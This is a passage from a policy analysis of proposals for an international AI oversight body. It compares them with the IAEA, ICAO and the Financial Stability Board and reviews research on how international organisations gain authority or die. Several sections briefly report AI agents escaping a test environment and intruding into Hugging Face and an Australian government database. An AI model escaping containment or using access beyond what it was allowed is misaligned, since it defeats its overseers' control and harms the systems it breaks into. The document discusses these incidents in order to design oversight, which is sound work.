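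Grossi repeated this to the Board five days later. By then, the agency had been unable to track the stock for about 18 months. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, had just ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*.

Iran's refusal only partly explains the inspectors' loss of access, since the attacks themselves drove them out. Inspectors can also lack access in a state that cooperates. For 2025, the agency could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine because conditions outside Ukraine's control prevented inspectors from verifying some of its material. In both countries, inspectors kept their legal rights but lacked access.

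### The call for an "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023 OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They proposed an international authority that would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict how developers used the resulting systems. The following month the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one.

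The OpenAI proposal called for more powers than the IAEA has. The agency cannot license a reactor, shut one down or fine its operator. National regulators hold those powers, and the agency's safety standards are mostly advisory. An authority that could restrict the release of Heron would have a role closer to the European Commission's in medicines.

Nuclear policy specialists Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British think tank, argued in June 2023 that the nuclear model would not work for AI. Ian Stewart, a non-proliferation researcher, made a similar case in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The most basic difficulty is that safeguards depend on material that is very hard to make and that inspectors can weigh, seal and count. A model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are a computer file. If a thief copies Heron's weights, the developer still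 has the original and nothing is missing from its inventory. Sealing the server would not help, because the copy could be running in another country.

Some researchers proposed counting computer chips instead. In March 2023, Yonadav Shavit suggested that inspectors could use records kept by specialised chips to check whether a developer had carried out a forbidden training run. Advanced chips are physical objects that few companies can make, so the comparison with uranium works much better for them. But they also do a lot of harmless work, and running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. Even if inspectors knew where all the chips were, they would still have to find out what a model could do.

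In August 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international body that would certify whether each country regulated its AI developers properly. Other countries would refuse AI products from those that failed. National regulators would inspect developers, and the international body would audit the regulators. This resembles the IAEA's reliance on national accounts of nuclear material, and it would keep most trade secrets from foreign inspectors. It would also let countries penalise violations without depending on the Security Council.

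The political bargain would be harder to copy. Most countries accepted nuclear inspections in return for access to civil technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament, while those powers kept their weapons and were largely exempt from inspection. The equivalent exemption in AI would cover the United States and China, so inspectors would have full access only in countries with less AI development to inspect. Proposals from 2026 for an international AI institution face the same problem.

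AI evaluators could adopt some of the IAEA's practices without a new treaty. A state can keep sensitive design documents on its own premises and let inspectors examine them there, and a developer could do the same with Heron's source code. An institute refused access could also formally state that it was unable to verify the model's safety. A regulator with power over releases could then act on that statement without proof that the model is dangerous.

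## Proposals for a central international AI body

Besides the nuclear agency, researchers and governments have looked for models for an international AI body in aviation, where a UN agency audits national regulators, and in finance, where a board of officials watches for risks that cross borders. Most of the proposals date from the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July and hacked the software platform Hugging Face. Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements at the UN General Assembly that September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Only five delegations had done so four years earlier.

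The proposals differ mainly in the job they would give a central body. As of 4 December 2026, governments had not set up any of the new bodies proposed.

| Proposal | The centre's job | Legal form | What stays with states |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) | Certify national regulators | Researchers' plan for an agreement among founding states | Licensing, inspecting and punishing developers |
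| Finland and Norway's call (September 2026) | Set standards, enable verification, convene states | Political statement asking UN members to explore an institution | The decision to create it, and all enforcement for now |
| Technology stability board (Canada, September 2026) | Evaluate models before release | Idea under discussion with allies | Not settled |
| Scientists' letter (October 2026) | Set containment standards and register incidents | Open letter | Enforcement and the choice of regulatory system |
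| Paris Call for AI Security (France, November 2026) | Common evaluation framework and a public store of results | Voluntary declaration by governments and developers | Liability law, protection of whistleblowers, enforcement |
| UN risk management framework (António Guterres, November 2026) | Common principles and comparable tests, with independent oversight | Appeal to member states; not a treaty | National rules and institutions |

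### Auditing regulators, as aviation does

In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack explain how the plan to certify national regulators could begin. A few major countries would agree on common standards and promise to ban imports of goods containing AI from uncertified countries, and perhaps to stop selling those countries specialised chips. This would give other countries a commercial reason to join. The plan excludes AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes.

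One of its models is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency in Montreal with 193 member states. ICAO sets minimum safety standards but cannot ground an aircraft. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries must accept each other's airworthiness certificates if the issuing country's requirements meet ICAO's minimum. This mutual recognition is safe only if countries apply the standards, and for decades ICAO largely relied on their assurances that they did. It began compulsory audits in 1999.

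The auditors work through several hundred standard questions on eight subjects, including aviation law, pilot licensing, airline operations and accident investigation. They might ask, for example, whether the regulator has enough qualified inspectors. The country's score is the percentage of satisfactory answers:

effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

A country with 420 satisfactory answers to 600 applicable questions scores 70%, close to the world average of recent years. ICAO's safety plan set every state a target of 85% by 2026, so many countries are still well short after a quarter-century of audits.

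If auditors find an immediate danger, ICAO gives the country a short time to correct it and publishes a warning if it doesn't. Other governments then impose penalties. In 2015 auditors found serious gaps in how Thailand certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea refused new flights by Thai carriers, and the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but the US did not restore the rating until 2025.

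Such an audit measures a regulator's general competence and may reveal little about its work on one product. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had scored well in ICAO's audits, and other regulators relied heavily on its assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, software acting on a faulty sensor reading repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing's own employees. A review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities found that the FAA had not known enough about the software to assess it independently.

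Foreign regulators then stopped following the FAA's lead. China grounded the 737 MAX the day after the second crash and the EU a day later, both before the FAA did on 13 March 2019. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. The EU's agency cleared it in January 2021, after its own review and test flights, and Canada added a cockpit procedure that the FAA had not required. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until 2023. The agreements on accepting one another's certificates remained in force, but the EU's agency said it would examine later American designs more closely.

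An International AI Organization could make the same mistake by certifying country A because its regulator had good laws and plenty of staff, even though that regulator could still miss what Heron can do. Countries B and C would need some ability to test Heron themselves, or at least to recognise a poor assessment. Certification would help more against a country that attracted developers by hardly regulating them.

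The import ban is also much harder to apply in AI than in aviation. Other countries could refuse Thai flights without much harm to themselves. The US federal government relies largely on voluntary commitments from AI developers, so an honest auditor would probably have to refuse to certify it. Members would then have to ban products built on American models, which include most of the best ones. Few governments could bear that loss, and the US could retaliate.

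### Standards, verification and a meeting of states

On 21 September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal with 22 names on it, including their own. Its text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), calls on companies to test models before deployment and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It calls on governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region can obtain trusted evaluations. It also calls on UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

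The 22 leaders represented 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Leaders from five of the ten members of the institutes' network signed: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). By late November, 32 states and the Commission supported the appeal, according to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill (HeadTopics, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*).

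Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The proposal's text is more cautious, and does not specify what the institution would verify, who would set the thresholds, or whether the states it convened could delay a release. It lists mandatory testing among the things companies should do, but does not specify which government would make the tests mandatory.

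The thresholds need the most work. If the institution had to call a meeting once a model could substantially help a novice with a chemical weapon, somebody would have to measure that help, with an agreed method and access to Heron before its release. If the developer did the measuring, the institution would learn of the danger only when the developer chose to report it. If national institutes did it, the institution would also face their problems with access and differing results. A meeting could still be valuable, because B and C would hear of the danger in time to prepare, even if A allowed the release.

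Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a world agreement would take years to negotiate while AI companies carried on as before. He wants the EU and the US to enforce their existing laws instead, including those against computer intrusion, with prison sentences or fines in the billions. This would certainly be quicker, but it would leave enforcement to the two governments with the most power over developers, and a country such as Kenya would have no say in whether they used that power.

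### Canada's technology stability board

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, wants an international body for AI similar to the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair. The G20 group of large economies created the board in 2009, after the financial crisis. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, who compare risks and agree on recommendations. It is not based on a treaty, cannot enforce its recommendations and does not supervise banks.

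The AI board would apparently do more than the Financial Stability Board. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, spoke of a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release to check that they worked as their developers intended, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* describes a body that would also regulate releases and receive incident reports. A board with all these tasks would be close to the authoritative centre in the Heron example, and would need legal powers that the Financial Stability Board has never had. If Canada means a forum like the financial one, its members would have to supply the test results themselves. Financial regulators can supply data to their forum because they collect it from banks by law,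 whereas most AI institutes depend on what developers agree to show them.

Solomon discussed the idea with his G7 counterparts on 22 September. In June, G7 leaders had discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to help selected countries or companies outside the US defend their computer systems by letting them use advanced American models, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Such a scheme could also make evaluators' access more predictable, but the US government would still choose the partners.

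On 3 December, days after an attack on Canadian government systems, Solomon said that the board had become more urgent and that Canada wanted to set something up "very quickly". Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that he did not directly answer when asked whether the board's creation was confirmed.

### A register of escapes

About 400 scientists from 34 countries called for a narrower body on 13 October 2026, in an open letter about AI that can carry out cyberattacks. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, they want an international organisation to set standards for containing such models (limiting what they can reach) and to keep a register of serious incidents. The scientists would begin by cutting frontier models off from outside networks. Every containment failure would be reported to the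 new body, which would eventually publish the report.

The letter gives nobody any legal power. Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist who signed it, compared the register to the study of air accidents, from which the whole industry learns. He added that countries could report incidents together without adopting the same system of regulation, according to the news site Arab48.

Yann LeCun did not sign, although he shared the 2018 Turing Award with two of the signatories, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures, not as evidence of a threat to humanity. The signatories partly agree about the causes, and *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them describing some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". This disagreement hardly matters for the register,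 because a list of careless mistakes would show developers which ones keep recurring, and air accident investigators likewise record loose bolts as well as design flaws. It matters more for the proposed standards, because if LeCun is right, developers may only need to follow the cybersecurity standards they already have.

The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had said a few days earlier that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. The Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to European authorities, but countries outside the EU have no right to see those reports.

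A register would need a rule for who reports an incident that crosses borders. In aviation, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the country that designed it may take part. An AI incident is harder to assign to one country. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. The victim was Australian, the developer was American, and the developer probably had the most useful logs. If only victims reported, the register would miss every intrusion they failed to notice. A complete register therefore needs developers to report too, and only national law can make them do it.

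An incident register would expand the central body's remit while taking very little from national bodies, less than any other task in these proposals. The founders of the institutes' network planned to monitor incidents, but the network no longer mentions this, and few governments have built their own systems. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, also singles out incident monitoring as a job for the UN. She would leave to national or regional bodies whatever they can do themselves.

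### The UN's common framework

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies: a scientific panel that assesses the evidence and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss it. Neither can test a model or give orders to a developer. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure their creation, told Stokel-Walker that the first chance to strengthen them would be a review in 2027 or 2028, though any member state can propose a resolution sooner.

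At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General Guterres asked states to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework" within the next year, backed by independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. dpa-AFX reports that he asked them to "begin discussions" on a framework when he spoke to reporters at the end of the summit, which governments could do without ever finishing one.

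The framework would combine safety tests, standards and transparency rules. Independent evaluators would examine advanced models, and countries would report serious incidents to one another. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres wants national approaches to fit together through comparable assessments and common terms, rather than a single system for everyone. Gill describes the framework as a structure on which countries can build their own safety institutions, not a treaty or regulation. On that basis, oversight could probably be independent and credible only if national laws gave evaluators access to the models.

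The proposal offers most to countries without an institute. High-income countries have 500 incident-response teams and low-income countries have six, according to figures from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* that Gill cited before the summit, HeadTopics reports. Common terms would help C's two chemists understand B's report on Heron, and training might let them test Heron in C's language. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted stronger protection. She said an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and a government should be able to switch off a model it had bought.

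Funding and support are uncertain. Guterres has proposed a fund for building countries' AI capacity, with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the hosts' closing statement named no donors. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will decide how hard to press for a framework due in November 2027.

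### The Paris Call and Britain's plans for the G20

France's president, Emmanuel Macron, took a quicker approach on 9 November 2026 by building on the existing network of institutes. The signatories of his Paris Call for AI Security promised a common framework, drawing on the network's work, for evaluating and managing the risks of advanced models. The framework would cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

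Developers also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. They committed to helping qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to building ways to interrupt a model's operation. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays for large-scale harm. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency did not announce a timetable or sanctions.

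The repository could become the most practical result. Someone would have to maintain it and check that two institutes' figures for the same model were comparable, but the network has no secretariat to do this. If the members created one, the centre would gain a task that no institute has now. The repository would also contain only what developers and governments were willing to publish, which might leave out the most alarming findings.

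The first six signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had also signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal. Britain, Japan and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting but were not among the first signatories, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*. The list of participants included no EU officials. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange on risk assessment but stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models.

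By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 leaders of AI companies among the signatories. In a video message to the Barbados summit, he argued that market access should depend on accepting the Paris principles. That would give the declaration the penalty it lacks, much like the import ban in Trager's plan. But France cannot impose such a condition alone, because the EU sets trade policy for its members.

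Britain intends to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek common standards for frontier AI. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN that the country could be an "honest broker" and draw up "a single set of global principles and standards", according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. He has also offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute. The G20 includes both the United States and China, and none of the autumn's appeals had them among its first signatories. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country can block an agreement, and it has no permanent staff to maintain standards. It would have to pass that work to another body, as it did when it created the Financial Stability Board. Burnham's standards and Carney's board could therefore become one project.

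### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have offered an arrangement that requires no central body. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow AI development until safety work and independent oversight could catch up, in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

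An evaluator who works inside a company can follow a model during training and watch how the company's own staff test it. A national institute that receives Heron for four days learns far less. But the evaluator's access depends on the company keeping its promise, and the company may be able to choose the evaluators and limit what they publish. A foreign government would have little reason to rely on a finding it could not see. An international body could address these problems by approving the evaluators, setting minimum reporting requirements and receiving the reports itself. It would need the developers' consent for all of this, unless their home governments made the arrangement compulsory.

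### Would one centre be better than several?

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp published *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* in 2020, three years before the first AI institutes opened. Drawing on the history of trade, environmental and arms control agreements, they found both advantages and drawbacks in a single body.

One advantage of a central body is that it can have the political weight to defend its rules against other interests. The World Trade Organization has done this so well that negotiators of environmental treaties hesitate to restrict trade. None of the bodies proposed in 2026 would have comparable weight without the United States. But together the states that signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal are a large market, and the EU can already fine developers. A body that represented all of them might get better access from a developer than any one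 institute could.

The other main advantage of a central body is efficiency. Separate forums repeat one another's work, and small countries cannot send experts to all of them. Within ten weeks in the autumn of 2026, governments dealt with AI safety in the Security Council, the G7, the Paris meeting and the Barbados summit, alongside the institutes' network and the UN's own panel and dialogue. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue in July had never before taken part in a debate on AI. These countries would gain most from a single forum. A country with a strong institute would save some travel and drafting but might have less influence.

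Central bodies, however, are slow, because more members and more subjects mean longer negotiations. In trade, for example, 23 countries agreed on tariff cuts in about seven months in 1947, while the round that began in 1986 involved 123 countries and lasted more than seven years. The UN has moved faster on AI, but still took two years to get from Guterres's advisory group in 2023 to the panel and the dialogue. In September 2025, more than 200 scientists and politicians asked governments to agree on binding "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026 (Jackson, 2025, *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late*). Less than a month before that deadline, the main proposals before governments are still appeals and voluntary commitments. The Paris Call offers a faster route by giving an existing network more to do, but its promoters saved time partly by leaving out sanctions.

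Cihon and colleagues also worry that central bodies are brittle. If one fails, or an industry captures it, there may be nobody else to do its job. The 737 MAX illustrates this risk even though the FAA is a national regulator, because many other regulators had come to depend on the FAA. The risk differs greatly between the proposals. If an incident register failed, countries would lose information, but each institute could continue testing. If a board with sole power to approve models had missed a danger in Heron, every member would have let the model in.

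The last main objection is that a body can seldom have both strict rules and a wide membership. The Paris climate agreement of 2015 is one example. Its negotiators relied mostly on national pledges with few legal obligations, partly so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The US has since left the agreement twice, so the other members accepted weaker rules without securing lasting US participation.

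The AI proposals face the same choice between broad membership and strict rules. Guterres's framework would be open to every country but not binding. Trager's organisation could start with a few countries and strict rules, then use trade to draw in the rest. The Finnish and Norwegian appeal postpones the choice, because the word "explore" commits nobody to either course. That wording probably made it easier to collect signatures from countries as different as Germany, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, but they will disagree when they have to define verification.

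Cihon and colleagues thought that a well-designed central body could improve on the present patchwork, but that a bad one might be worse, because governments would find it hard to replace. They also thought that having several bodies could help or harm in two ways. A country can take its case to whichever forum suits it best, which may weaken the rules or help it get around a blockage. Separate bodies may also contradict one another, or may coordinate well enough without a central one.

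### What Washington might accept

The US administration opposes binding international rules. At the Security Council's meeting on AI on 23 September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Trump has attributed the growing calls for regulation to a conspiracy. China took the opposite position at the same meeting. In July 2025 it had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. The US is even less likely to join that organisation than a UN body, which it already rejects.

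Yet the US still takes part in international discussions on AI. Bessent joined the Paris meeting, UN officials expected a senior American diplomat in Barbados, and the US has agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents. It also remains a member of the institutes' network. The administration seems willing to exchange information and work on methods as long as no international body can tell American companies what to do. The US position could also shift less visibly if a planned self-regulatory body for the US industry changes who represents the country in technical work.

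The proposals differ in how much they need the backing of American law. A register of incidents or a repository of test results could start without it, though there would be gaps wherever a US developer or agency withheld a report. Common methods need it even less, because anyone can use them on open-weight models. But most frontier developers outside China are American, so an institution that had to verify their claims before release would depend on the companies' consent and on the White House, which has already interrupted Britain's access once.

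The other governments could agree on strict rules among themselves and require American developers to accept them as a condition of selling in their markets. The EU has done this by itself with the AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed its voluntary code of practice. A wider group would have more to offer developers that complied. It would also have to stay united if the US government threatened tariffs or told developers to withhold their newest models, and no group of governments has yet had to do that over AI.

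## Whether central bodies expand over time

If a government joins one of the proposed AI bodies, that body may later seek more authority than its founders gave it. Many international organisations that last for decades gain authority, usually in small steps and with their members' consent, but a large minority gain none. More than a third of the international organisations created since 1815 no longer exist.

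### Ways to measure growth

Whether a central body has grown depends on the measure, because it can gain legal tasks, binding powers, exclusive competence, staff or money, and it often gains one of these without the others. The IAEA took on new kinds of verification while its members froze its budget in real terms. The EMA's budget rose by 22% in 2025, mostly to pay national agencies more for their work. The AI Office gained exclusive competence over two groups of AI systems in July 2026, but the law required only that it have "adequate resources" for the job.

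Political scientists also distinguish two ways governments give up control. Hooghe, Marks and colleagues (2017) define political authority as the power to make collective decisions that others recognise a duty to obey. States *delegate* authority when they let an independent secretariat or court take part in decisions. They *pool* it when they decide together under rules that weaken each state's veto. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, expect different motives for each. Delegation makes it easier to organise cooperation, which gets harder as the number of members and subjects grows, whereas pooling requires governments to give up their vetoes.

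Under the EU's proposed Digital Networks Act, national regulators would both pool and delegate more of their authority. They would pool more because BEREC's board would need only a simple majority to make decisions, and delegate more because the office's own staff would chair the working groups.

An organisation can score high on pooling and low on delegation, or the reverse. In 2010 the International Maritime Organization (IMO) was in the top tenth of 76 organisations for pooling, because its members can adopt rules and budgets by simple majority, but its 300 staff mainly supported committees of governments. In the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), the secretariat proposes almost all policy and the court hears cases from private individuals, but governments kept their vetoes in every policy area except peacekeeping.

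### Four explanations for growth

Ernst Haas, who studied the European Coal and Steel Community in the 1950s, expected cooperation on one task to create pressure for cooperation on related ones. A common market in coal works badly, for instance, if each country's railways charge more to carry foreign coal. Haas called this spillover, and he expected the centre to grow step by step as the firms and officials who gained from one step asked for the next. By this reasoning, a body that evaluated AI models would in time also supervise the products built on them.

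Mark Pollack's *Delegation, Agency, and Agenda Setting in the European Community* (1997) argues that governments give tasks to a central body to save effort or to make their promises to one another more credible, and that they supervise it through committees, budgets and courts. On this account, the central body should grow mostly through laws that governments vote for, with conditions attached. It should gain more authority than they intended only where they disagree among themselves or cannot easily see what it is doing.

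In *Rules for the World* (2004), Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argued that officials in international organisations have authority of their own because people trust expertise and impartial rules, and that these officials tend to define problems in ways that suit their own methods. At the International Monetary Fund, for example, staff responded to disappointing results by attaching conditions to more parts of a borrower's economy. Their argument predicts growth that begins in the secretariat, often without any change in the law.

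Stanley Hoffmann, by contrast, argued in 1966 that governments would share economic tasks but keep those that touched national security and the state's survival. If he was right, governments should most often refuse to give a central body authority over policing, defence and secret information, and the body's growth should stall as it approaches those areas.

A single expansion can fit several of these explanations. The most useful clues for telling them apart are who wanted the expansion, whether the law had to change, and where it stopped.

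### Authority in 76 organisations

In *From Scoring to Aggregation*, a chapter of their study, Hooghe and colleagues scored 76 international organisations for each year from 1950 to 2010, or for as much of that period as the organisation existed. They examined six kinds of decision: admitting members, suspending them, amending the treaty, setting the budget, dealing with members that do not pay, and making policy. For each, they scored from 0 to 1 how far independent bodies took part in setting the agenda, making the final decision and settling disputes. The delegation score is an average of averages:

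delegation = average, over the six kinds of decision, of (agenda setting + final decision + dispute settlement) ÷ 3

The average organisation's score rose from 0.18 in 1992 to 0.24 in 2010, after rising by only 0.02 in the previous 17 years. The 0.06 increase is about what one organisation would gain (1 ÷ 3 ÷ 6) if a secretariat with no other role gained the sole right to draft the budget. Mean pooling rose from 0.29 in 1975 to 0.30 in 1992 and 0.35 in 2010. These averages cover the 51 organisations that existed throughout those 35 years, so they leave out any that closed during that period.

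Across the full sample, delegation rose in 44 organisations, fell in five and stayed the same in 27. Pooling rose in 37 and fell in 12. Governments sometimes take authority back, but less often than they give it. An organisation can also last a long time without gaining delegated authority. The Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine, which dates from 1815, had a delegation score of zero for the whole period.

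The scores offer little evidence that authority grows automatically. Hooghe and colleagues found almost no relationship between an organisation's level of delegation and how much its score changed. The organisations with the most pooling had mostly started with it, so a treaty's original terms can matter more than anything that happens later. This does not refute Haas, because the scores measure how organisations make decisions and give little information about how many subjects they cover.

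Pollack's account fits the evidence better. Governments almost always limited secretariats' formal role to setting the agenda, so officials could draft and propose but governments made the final decisions. Secretariats made final decisions in only two organisations.

Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019), in *Online appendix to “A Theory of International Organization”*, argue that organisations add new policy fields more readily when their members form a community. They also consider whether heavy trade between members explains the expansion instead. If community is the cause, an AI body that included both the United States and China would probably widen its remit more slowly than one made up of EU members.

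The dataset can miss growth that would matter a great deal for AI evaluation. ICAO, the aviation body, began compulsory audits of national regulators in 1999, yet its delegation score was stable. A later release, *International authority* (2023), extends the authority scores to 2019.

### Independence and binding force

Zürn, Tokhi and Binder (2021), in *The International Authority Database*, pay more attention to what organisations can do to their members. They drew a sample of 34 from the 174 organisations active in 2012, balanced by region and subject, and coded each one from its founding to 2013 using more than 1,000 legal documents. They scored seven functions, including rule-making, monitoring and enforcement. For each function, they combined the body's independence from individual governments (autonomy) with the force of its decisions (bindingness), both on a scale from 0 to 1:

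authority = √(autonomy × bindingness)

Suppose an AI body's experts work independently, scoring 0.9 for autonomy, but their findings bind almost nobody, scoring 0.1 for binding force. The body's authority is then 0.3, below the simple average of 0.5. If governments agreed to make the findings more binding and raised that score to 0.4, authority would double to 0.6. A body with no binding force has no authority on this measure, however independent its experts are.

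The average organisation scored 0.27 in 2010. The EU scored highest, at 0.70. Averaged over all years, agenda setting scored 0.45, enforcement 0.17 and monitoring 0.14. Monitoring is the function closest to testing a developer's model, since it includes the right to inspect and to collect information that members might prefer to keep. It also grew only weakly, which fits Hoffmann's expectation that governments guard sensitive matters. (The database has a separate function called "evaluation", but this means reviewing the organisation's own work.)

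Differences in authority between organisations were about three times as large as changes within the same organisation over time. An organisation's starting point therefore seems to predict its authority better than its age does.

Zürn and colleagues conclude that authority has grown, but their evidence probably exaggerates the trend. Their chart of the seven functions adds up the scores of all the organisations, so the total rises whenever governments create a new one, even if the existing ones gain no authority. The sample excludes every organisation that had closed by 2012. It also excludes bodies created by other international organisations, so the results do not directly describe agencies such as the EMA and ESMA.

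The two datasets can rank the same organisation very differently. Among the 33 organisations in both, the Bank for International Settlements comes third for pooling in Hooghe and colleagues' scores but 26th for authority in Zürn and colleagues'. The UN comes 19th for delegation in the first but second for authority in the second, largely because only Zürn and colleagues count its power to impose sanctions on countries that threaten peace.

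Both datasets rely mainly on formal rules, which can differ from practice. They would not record the IAEA's decision, made under existing agreements, to plan inspections around whole countries. They would also omit the agency's loss of access in Iran, where its inspectors kept all their legal rights.

### Organisations that die or go dormant

Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted 561 international organisations created since 1815 and found that 218 of them, or 39%, had ceased to exist. They lasted 23 years on average, and about half ended within two decades. Their work often continued, since successors replaced 61 of them and another 40 merged into or joined existing organisations. Technical and scientific organisations were less likely than most to cease to exist, which is mildly encouraging for a body that measures AI.

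Researchers disagree about why international organisations die. In *What Kills International Organizations?*, which covers 1815 to 2016, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni finds that external shocks are a leading cause. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, studied 150 organisations, of which 89 were still alive in 2014, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced and nine had joined another organisation. They found that none of the pressures they tested, including wars between members and economic decline, explained which ones died. Only the size of the secretariat did, and organisations with more than 50 staff were more likely to survive.

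Part of the disagreement may come from definitions, since Debre and Dijkstra do not count replacements and mergers as deaths. Their result on staff is also weakened by missing data. They had exact numbers for only 100 organisations, and most of the organisations with missing numbers had failed. They classed a secretariat as small if older reference works gave no sign of a sizeable staff, so some dead organisations may count as small simply because nobody recorded their staff. Governments may also have given more staff to the organisations they already meant to keep.

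Even so, the data on staff are relevant to Barnett and Finnemore's argument. Debre and Dijkstra found that secretariats had grown considerably over the decades, but mostly in organisations that started large. Only six organisations moved from the small group to the large one. On this evidence, a secretariat of five or ten people running an AI network would probably stay small.

Large organisations can die too. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) identified 21 major ones that had died since 1815, though they died at a much lower rate than minor ones.

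An organisation can also survive without achieving much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined 70 organisations that promote free trade among their members, between 1948 and 2013. She classed an organisation as alive in a given year if it was active and its members traded at least as much as their size, distance and other circumstances would predict. She classed it as a zombie if it was active but its members traded less than that. About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead. Trade is a rough test, because an organisation's members may trade little for reasons it cannot control.

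Gray attributes the differences mainly to whether a secretariat can attract good staff and act independently. The Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM put its secretariat in Guyana when the country was relatively prosperous, but struggled to fill senior posts after Guyana became poorer and more violent. An AI body would have to compete for specialists with the companies it evaluated, wherever it was based.

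She also describes an expansion that spillover theory would not predict. Governments founded ECOWAS to liberalise trade. It achieved little of this, but in 1990 it expanded into security by intervening in Liberia's civil war. A wider remit therefore does not prove that a body is doing well.

In a newer policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray recommends comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record, and distinguishes between life, stagnation, change and decline. The AI institutes' network has published no new joint tests since its third exercise but has written more guidance, so by that standard it looks more like change than stagnation.

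Member departures are another sign to watch. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* that an international organisation is more likely to die when a larger share of its members leaves. Yet organisations tend to survive the departure of a region's dominant power, which often returns, sometimes after reforms. Their data end in 2014, before the United States ordered its withdrawal from 66 international bodies in January 2026. An American departure might be harder for an AI network to survive, because most of the leading developers outside China would leave with it.

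### The cases side by side

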